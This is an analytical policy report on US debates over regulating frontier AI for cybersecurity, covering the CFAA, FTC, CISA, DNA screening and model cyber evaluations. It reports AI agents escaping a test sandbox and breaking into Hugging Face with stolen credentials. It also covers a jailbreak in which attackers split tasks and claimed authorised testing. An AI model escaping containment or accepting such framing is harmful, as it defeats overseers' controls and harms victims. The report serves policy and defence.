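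A company's motives do not determine whether a rule would prevent attacks, and Anthropic could benefit from a law that also made the country safer. But the accusation is a good reason to read the clauses on pre-emption and exclusive authority closely, since they determine what the public gives up in exchange. In his November essay, Amodei supports leaving states largely free to adopt stronger protections and promises to make legislation of this kind a top priority. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills in practice, and has suggested testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

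## The case for voluntary cooperation and existing law

President Trump, his adviser David Sacks and some congressional Republicans believe the government can deal with dangerous AI without new binding rules on developers. Analysts at several libertarian and conservative institutes agree. They argue that hacking, fraud and theft are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. They expect rules written for today's models to be outdated before taking effect, and they think companies will share more information with a government that cannot punish them for it. They also believe the country is safer if American companies lead in AI and American defenders get the best models early.

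The administration chose this policy after considering a stricter one. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 would have made government review mandatory, and a later draft set a 90-day review period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump called off the signing of the later draft in May, reportedly after several prominent tech executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). In the order it issued in June, the White House promises security through "working collaboratively with the private sector".

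### Criminal law and the agent that nobody instructed

Two House subcommittees discussed existing law on 2 December 2026 at *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a House Oversight Committee hearing on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where current laws are inadequate before Congress writes new ones. He cited the laws against fraud and theft, as well as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

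Burlison's argument is strong when a criminal uses AI to hack a bank. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, whether the thief or a model wrote the exploit. The executive order makes such cases a priority for prosecutors, along with identity fraud and wire fraud committed with AI. The order creates no new offences, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes, so prosecutors may bring more cases but must still prove the same things. They can charge a hacker in Russia or North Korea but can seldom arrest one. Prosecution also comes after the attack, whereas supporters of binding rules want to keep criminals from getting a model's help to carry it out.

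The law fits less well when an AI agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to enter. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) describe how the company was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models ran in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) connected to the outside only through third-party software. On 9 July they found a vulnerability in that software and got onto the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions in less than two days. They used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for their task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

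A person who carried out this break-in would almost certainly face charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI directed or suggested the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, said he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it now stands.

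Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue that it could be reckless to run a skilled hacking model with its safeguards disabled and a path to the internet. Someone who did so might then fall under a CFAA clause covering a person who "recklessly causes damage". However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the clause still requires the access to be intentional, so the gap remains.

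They also cite the Morris worm, a self-copying program that took down parts of the early internet in 1988. A court upheld the conviction of its creator, Robert Morris, even though the worm had spread without further direction from him. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked how OpenAI's case differs, since both were experiments that escaped. One difference is that Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its models contained.

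That defence may weaken as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance of what its agents might do. This is a good argument that later companies were careless, but it is weaker as proof of intent, because a company can know that its model might break in somewhere without knowing that it is entering a particular server without permission.

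A court would also have to decide who gained access. In August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim over a shopping assistant built into the AI company Perplexity's browser. The court reasoned that an AI agent is a tool, not a person, and that the user's own browser had contacted Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the decision depended on this technical design. A laboratory test has no customer, and the developer's own machines may contact the victim directly, so under the same reasoning a court could find that the developer gained access. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer intended to do so.

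So far they have shown little interest in trying. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models with the intent to commit a crime. Nobody had filed criminal charges over the Hugging Face breach by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", which would be one answer to Burlison's question about where the law is inadequate. Bailey doubts that a change would help much, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

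Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked, holds a view closer to Burlison's. He said in September that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and that the main task is to enforce it and adapt it to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). But the lack of charges suggests that adapting it would take more than enforcement.

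### The Federal Trade Commission and the civil courts

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prefers a law that does not depend on intent. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Chilson told the December hearing that the main enforcement tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which lets the agency investigate developers' data-security practices.

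Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In the Hugging Face case, the commission could ask why OpenAI reduced its safeguards while leaving a route to the internet. It would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in. If the company had told customers that its tests were sealed off, the commission could also call that claim deceptive.

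This fits Chilson's view of what went wrong. He told the hearing that people "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", and the law can require them to do so with reasonable care. Chilson and METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, say the series of break-ins happened partly because companies deliberately lowered their guardrails during tests. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) similarly argues that talk of AI going rogue leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

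Section 5 also has gaps. It protects consumers, and the direct victim was a company, so the FTC would probably have to show a risk to the people whose data Hugging Face held. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can order the company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company disobeys. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, and a foreign developer with no American business could ignore such an order.

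Victims can also sue. The CFAA allows civil claims, but only over a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent, and it excludes claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence suit fits better. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a loss. Each incident makes the next easier to foresee, which would help a negligence plaintiff more than a prosecutor. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that California has also limited the defences companies can raise when AI causes harm. This route has some support in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed giving AI labs a "liability exemption".

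Negligence law works badly when the loss is very small or very large. If an AI agent copies files and breaks nothing, the victim may lose little beyond the cost of investigating, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Some victims will never know they have a claim. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems, and two of the three had not noticed. By contrast, the damage from an engineered epidemic could exceed everything a developer owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit would not deter the developer enough.

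Foreign law may not help when the server is abroad. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health website, Mills reported. Britain's computer-crime statute dates from 1990, long before such agents existed. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in British law and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

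### Whether rules can keep up

Burlison also doubts that Congress can legislate fast enough. He told the December hearing that if a regulation takes two or three years to develop, the technology will probably look entirely different by then. House Speaker Mike Johnson went further in September, saying Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the models, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

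The FRONTIER Act's fixed computing threshold partly supports Burlison's point, but existing law can become outdated too. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, and lawyers now disagree about whether it covers an AI agent. Burlison's point is a better argument for writing adaptable rules than for having none. A statute could let an agency revise its thresholds as models improve, as the executive order does. A duty of reasonable care can also stay current, since courts can judge a company by the precautions available at the time, but a developer may not learn which precautions were enough until someone sues.

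The Speaker is right that developers know their models better than Congress does. That is a reason to consult them, but their knowledge does not answer the argument that they suffer only part of the harm when something goes wrong.

### What companies tell the government

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model may hesitate to report it to an agency that could fine it or block its next release. It risks much less by telling an agency that can only offer advice. Supporters of voluntary testing can also point to CAISI, which has been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release since 2024. Many of the other leading labs joined in May 2026. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute argues that developers could share models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to respond without any new law.

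Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worries most about how officials would use the power to refuse approval. He describes how China's registration scheme for AI services became a licensing system that also checks the services for ideology. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a risk of political misuse even in the voluntary order. Loesel shows that companies will cooperate without compulsion, but he does not compare how much they disclose with and without it.

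The July break-ins are mixed evidence for voluntary cooperation. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until days later. Anthropic found its incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its test records. But both companies came forward and described the incidents in considerable detail.

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the December hearing that gaps in reporting could keep regulators from spotting threats across the private sector. He wants CISA to implement a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. To preserve some of the candour that Loesel values, Congress could require developers to report incidents but bar agencies from using the reports to impose fines. Companies might still worry that a report would delay their next model.

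### Early access and the American lead

Defenders need the best models because attackers will use AI to work faster than people can respond. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, described a demonstration in which Anthropic told Mythos to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts. The model did both, then fixed the flaw. Garbarino concluded that the country cannot keep defending itself "at human speed". Some Democrats also see a need for haste. James Walkinshaw of Virginia said defenders could gain the advantage by deploying the most advanced models faster than attackers, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*.

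Defenders can have early access without an early public release, as they did with Mythos. The case against delay is therefore strongest when a review would keep a model from defenders as well as the public. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable and Mythos makes the effect of losing that access easier to judge. Garbarino himself doesn't want to slow down, but he does want testing and guardrails. Access also solves only part of the problem. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the December hearing that too few organisations have adopted AI defences, although awareness is growing.

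Burlison warned at the same hearing of "enormous economic and national security implications" if the United States lost its lead in AI. A country with the best models can look for flaws in its own networks before an enemy with weaker models finds them, and its armed forces get the strongest tools. How much a rule would narrow the lead depends on how close China is and how long it would delay US developers.

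Some conservative analysts have supported binding rules while also wanting the US to lead in AI. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*, written in 2024, called that lead decisive for national security but also recommended mandatory incident reporting and oversight of training for the strongest models. An essay from the Biden years in City Journal, the institute's magazine, argued that the government should focus on understanding AI rather than regulating it, but also called for strict cybersecurity standards at the labs building the most powerful models. These positions are consistent because a lead is worth much less if a rival can steal the model weights.

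### Chilson's fallback

Chilson told the December hearing that if existing law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms", the government could establish a "clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI". White understood him to mean that the FTC could do this. Such a duty would be a binding rule, much like the duty of care in the Senate negotiators' draft. It would also close the gap over intent, because a developer could break the duty through carelessness alone.

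The scope of the duty would depend largely on the meaning of "grave". The agents that entered Hugging Face copied data but did little lasting damage, so the duty might not cover that incident, even though it exposed the weakness of the CFAA. Regulators could avoid this gap by treating the loss of control over a capable hacking agent as a grave risk in itself, whatever the agent did.

At the same hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for more than Chilson did, including mandatory tests of the strongest models' hacking abilities before release, a requirement to report serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators. Under Chilson's duty, a developer would decide which precautions were reasonable and be held responsible for that decision if something went wrong, whereas Plummer also wants outsiders to check the safeguards.

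The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, falls partly between voluntary cooperation and mandatory checks before release. Johnson reported that it would require companies to publish and enforce their own safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. For most computer break-ins, a penalty afterwards might be enough to make developers more careful. But a penalty is a poor substitute for a check before release when the risk is a biological weapon, because the harm could be irreversible.

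Chilson's offer applies only if existing law fails, and the 2026 break-ins are a fair test of whether it does. If prosecutors, the FTC and the civil courts hold nobody responsible for them, it will be hard to argue that developers already have enough reason to be careful.

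## The case for protecting targets instead of regulating models

Some security specialists would have the government focus on securing computer networks and DNA sales rather than on regulating AI developers. They expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever Washington does, through cheaper training, foreign developers and open-weight models, so they think a law that held one model back would gain a few months at most. Whichever model attackers use, they still have to break into a network, and many ways of making a biological weapon still involve buying DNA from a company, so safeguards at those points would remain useful.

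One recent attack shows the appeal of protecting targets. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker got in with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, so ordinary security would probably have stopped the break-ins whether or not the attacker used AI. But supporters of regulating models can also cite this case, because the developers of those AI services could have cut off the attacker's access.

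Like the case for voluntary cooperation, this position leaves AI developers alone, but it accepts binding rules on others. Hospitals and utilities would have to report break-ins, software makers would have to pay for careless flaws, and DNA suppliers would have to check their orders. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), by contrast, objects even to a government clearinghouse for software flaws and would leave disclosure to the industry's own norms. Some people who want stronger targets do not call for compulsion. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relies mainly on money, free tools and expert help for small firms, open-source software projects and the ageing control systems at water and electric utilities.

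### The vulnerability clearinghouse

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse required by the June executive order. AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can sort them, and several researchers often report the same one. Gold Eagle's software takes in these reports, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. Each qualifying report opens a case in VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing disclosure platform, where specialists work with the software's maker on a fix. The clearinghouse then tells agencies and infrastructure operators which repairs matter most. Companies take part voluntarily, and the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse does not replace the existing disclosure programmes.

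A month after its launch, the programme had few public results. The experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that it would help much with finding or checking flaws, because companies had already got better at telling real ones from AI-generated nonsense. Most researchers will also keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for theft by foreign intelligence services.

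The same experts saw more value in the last step. The government knows which industries criminals and foreign states are targeting, so it can tell a utility which of a hundred patches to install first. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that this could help local governments and other small operators most, since they cannot do the analysis themselves. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, because without one, nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had worked.

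Companies also have a legal reason to withhold information about their flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that a bank reporting its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about threats, but Congress has let it lapse twice, for six weeks in late 2025 and for three days in early 2026. The law expires again on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

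The lapses may have done less damage than the industry fears. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies that exchange threat data, has seen little change in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension. His observation is stronger evidence about established partners, who already trust one another, than about a bank deciding whether to send its first report to a new Treasury programme.

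### CISA's staff and budget

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the clearinghouse is unnecessary. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning operators, and that the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry.

CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, early in Trump's second term. In June the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said it probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). On 25 November the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add more than 400 in the coming months. Those numbers match Mullin's estimate but would replace only about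 60% of the people who left. The White House did not say how many staff CISA would have after the hiring, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026).

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would instead cut CISA's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts*. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, put the cut at $700 million and the possible layoffs at 900. The two articles may use different baselines. On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, $77 million more than it received for 2026 by MeriTalk's calculation. Their plan includes over $60 million for hiring and would keep at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity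 adviser for every state.

Those advisers matter because small utilities rarely have a security team. At a confirmation hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent people to brief the states, and that the proposed cuts would fall on the programmes that do this work. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, replied that more money does not necessarily mean more security and promised an analysis of the gaps. He may be right about money in general, but CISA still needs people to deliver its warnings. Its October strategy also narrows the agency's focus to the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, and does not identify the services that will get less, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). A small town's water plant could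 easily become a lower priority.

Other agencies have even fewer resources. GAO found that the Department of Agriculture had nobody working full time on its duty to help the food industry manage cyber risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026). The industry's information-sharing centre counted 295 ransomware incidents in 2025, up from 167 in 2023.

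### Incident reports and voluntary standards

The most developed binding rule on operators comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will require them to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can then compare reports, notice that the same group is attacking several utilities, and warn the rest. The rule will cover larger organisations in 16 sectors, and some others, such as hospitals, regardless of size. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks estimated that it will cover about 316,000 organisations. CISA will be able to subpoena those that don't report.

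None of this is in force. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law. The rule will then require operators to report break-ins but not to prevent them, and CISA will need analysts to read the reports.

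Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced a gentler bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in the House on 22 October. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, 180 days to convene a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators. The group would write standards for using AI in defence, which the institute would have to publish within a year of setting up the roundtable, so they could arrive as late as 18 months after enactment. The institute would also work with industry on ways to detect and stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of an American one. All of the standards would be voluntary, MeriTalk reported, so the bill would not create the binding duties that distinguish this camp's position.

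### Patches and the people who write software

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Security researchers at Mandiant, a Google company, said in March that patches appeared on average seven days after attackers had an exploit. That figure measures only the software maker's delay. A hospital or a city government must then find every copy of the program, test the patch on systems it can't risk breaking, and often wait until it can switch them off.

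A flaw in Java, one of the most widely used programming platforms, shows how much work installing a fix can take. Java's maintainers released a fix on 17 November, the same day researchers made the flaw public. But the flaw was in the software that runs Java programs, so organisations had to replace that software everywhere it was installed, and the tools that normally look for vulnerable components could not detect the flaw, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

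A directive that CISA issued in June gives federal civilian agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous security flaws, but it doesn't bind hospitals, utilities or cities. Congress could extend such a deadline to them, but a three-day limit would do little for a rural water system with one part-time technician, and a fine would take money the system could have spent on the repair. A binding rule for small operators needs to come with funding.

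Victims cannot fix some weaknesses themselves. Hackaday reported that in November an attacker used a vulnerability in Optimizely, whose code many websites load to test page designs, to put malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the bank HSBC. None of them could have patched Optimizely's product. This is the main argument for software liability, which would make the maker pay when its carelessness lets an attacker in. Most software licences disclaim that responsibility. The Biden administration asked Congress to change this in 2023, without success. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that treats software as a product for liability purposes. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and compensates individuals but not businesses.

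Liability would give software makers the same incentive that supporters of model regulation want to give AI developers. But it would take years to work, because companies would change their habits only as courts decided cases. An American statute would probably have to exempt volunteers who maintain free software, since they have no money to pay damages.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

There is a similar argument in biology. Researchers routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it chemically. Before shipping, a supplier can use software to compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and have a specialist review any close match. It can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. Checking the customer still works when the software misses a dangerous sequence.

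Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but as with AI models, a buyer with bad intentions needs only one company that does not check. By the end of 2025, no federal statute required all suppliers to screen. A 2024 federal framework would have made researchers with government grants buy only from suppliers that do. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for such a condition, which would still not cover buyers who use private money. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed a bill to require the suppliers themselves to screen.

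AI has also made screening harder. Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI design tools can propose proteins that look different and might work the same way. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues ran more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern through four screening tools, which missed many of them. After their makers updated the software, the tools caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked. The result suggests that suppliers can fix a weakness quickly, but it took a deliberate search to find this one, and design tools keep improving.

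### Old equipment, other routes and the value of time

Defenders often cannot patch the systems that matter most. A water plant may run on controllers whose maker stopped supporting them years ago, and replacing them can mean shutting the plant. Operators can still protect such equipment in other ways. In November, CISA and four federal partners warned operators about attacks on industrial refrigeration and advised them to turn off remote access they did not need and to secure the rest. A controller that is not connected to the internet is much harder to attack from the other side of the world. But some operators need remote access because they have too few staff to visit every site.

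DNA screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, or about someone who gets a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory's stocks. A government that relied on screening alone would leave these threats to other defences, though how much an AI model could help someone carry them out is a separate question. For nuclear weapons, controls on enriched uranium and plutonium already serve the same purpose as screening.

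If dangerous abilities will spread within months, as this camp argues, defences as slow as the reporting rule will arrive too late. Supporters of model regulation reply that their rules could give defenders some of the time they need. Whitesides makes a similar argument about theft, saying that every month the United States keeps its progress from China is "a month we gain to build the safeguards". The extra time helps only if defenders use it. A 60-day review would give a well-staffed bank time for several rounds of repairs if it knew which flaws to fix, but a utility with unsupported controllers and no budget would be no better protected at the end.

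Congress could both regulate models and protect targets. Gottheimer asked for compulsory model reviews and a better-funded CISA in the same speech. The two approaches rely on different laws and mostly different agencies, although both need government security specialists, who are scarce. If Congress could pass only one this year, hiring people to help hospitals and water systems would have the advantage of working against old methods of attack as well as new ones. It would do much less about an engineered pathogen, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed with a software patch.

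## How much frontier models add to cyberattacks

The case for binding rules on AI developers depends partly on how much a frontier model helps an attacker. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, turn it into an exploit, get into the network, move from machine to machine and take the data before anyone reacts. Researchers can test these skills separately, and AI models have improved more at some than at others.

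### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Much of the debate concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Two months later, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on it in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. One, for example, describes 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards using each flaw to run its own code.

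Scores on the index had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was around three months ahead.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so they were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort.

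The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in the code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was mainly better at telling which ones were real and serious. That could still save an attacker a lot of time, because someone who can test each suspected flaw with a working exploit does not have to check them all by hand.

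Evidence that models are getting better at finding software flaws has become stronger since June. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

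These results do not fully separate the two skills, because a model could solve some of the challenges by exploiting a known flaw. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. GPT-6 Astra did exploit a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% against 51% on Irregular's evasion tasks.

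### Running a whole intrusion

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well frontier models can carry out entire intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

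AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The models started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and they were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

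AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The exact pace is uncertain because the test has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI needed a harder test.

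On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and each machine runs software that looks for attacks. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and nobody planted a route for attackers through it. The models had a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section and gave them no other guidance.

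Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* had reported in July that it nearly completed The Last Ones. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that the range took five months to design and build, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

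Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's main caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models impersonate machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. The test is therefore much better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how it would get in.

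Some conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models worked alone, while a criminal could step in when one got stuck. AISI thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given how those companies usually manage their security.

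### Attacks since 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic gave an early account of a largely automated cyberattack. Two months earlier, it had noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations, and it concluded with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, according to Fox News' *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*. They got past the model's safeguards by dividing the attack into harmless-looking steps and telling Claude that it was doing authorised security testing.

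Claude explored the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people approved the major decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and treating public information as secret. The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* reported that the hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. The 80 to 90% estimate doesn't show how much Claude added to the attack, since a state-sponsored team might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though probably more slowly.

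Such attacks became much more common in the autumn of 2026, after a Chinese engineer released ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's security. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or China's DeepSeek and names a target. AI agents then divide the job into goals, plan the steps, run ordinary hacking tools and write a report on what worked. The engineer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

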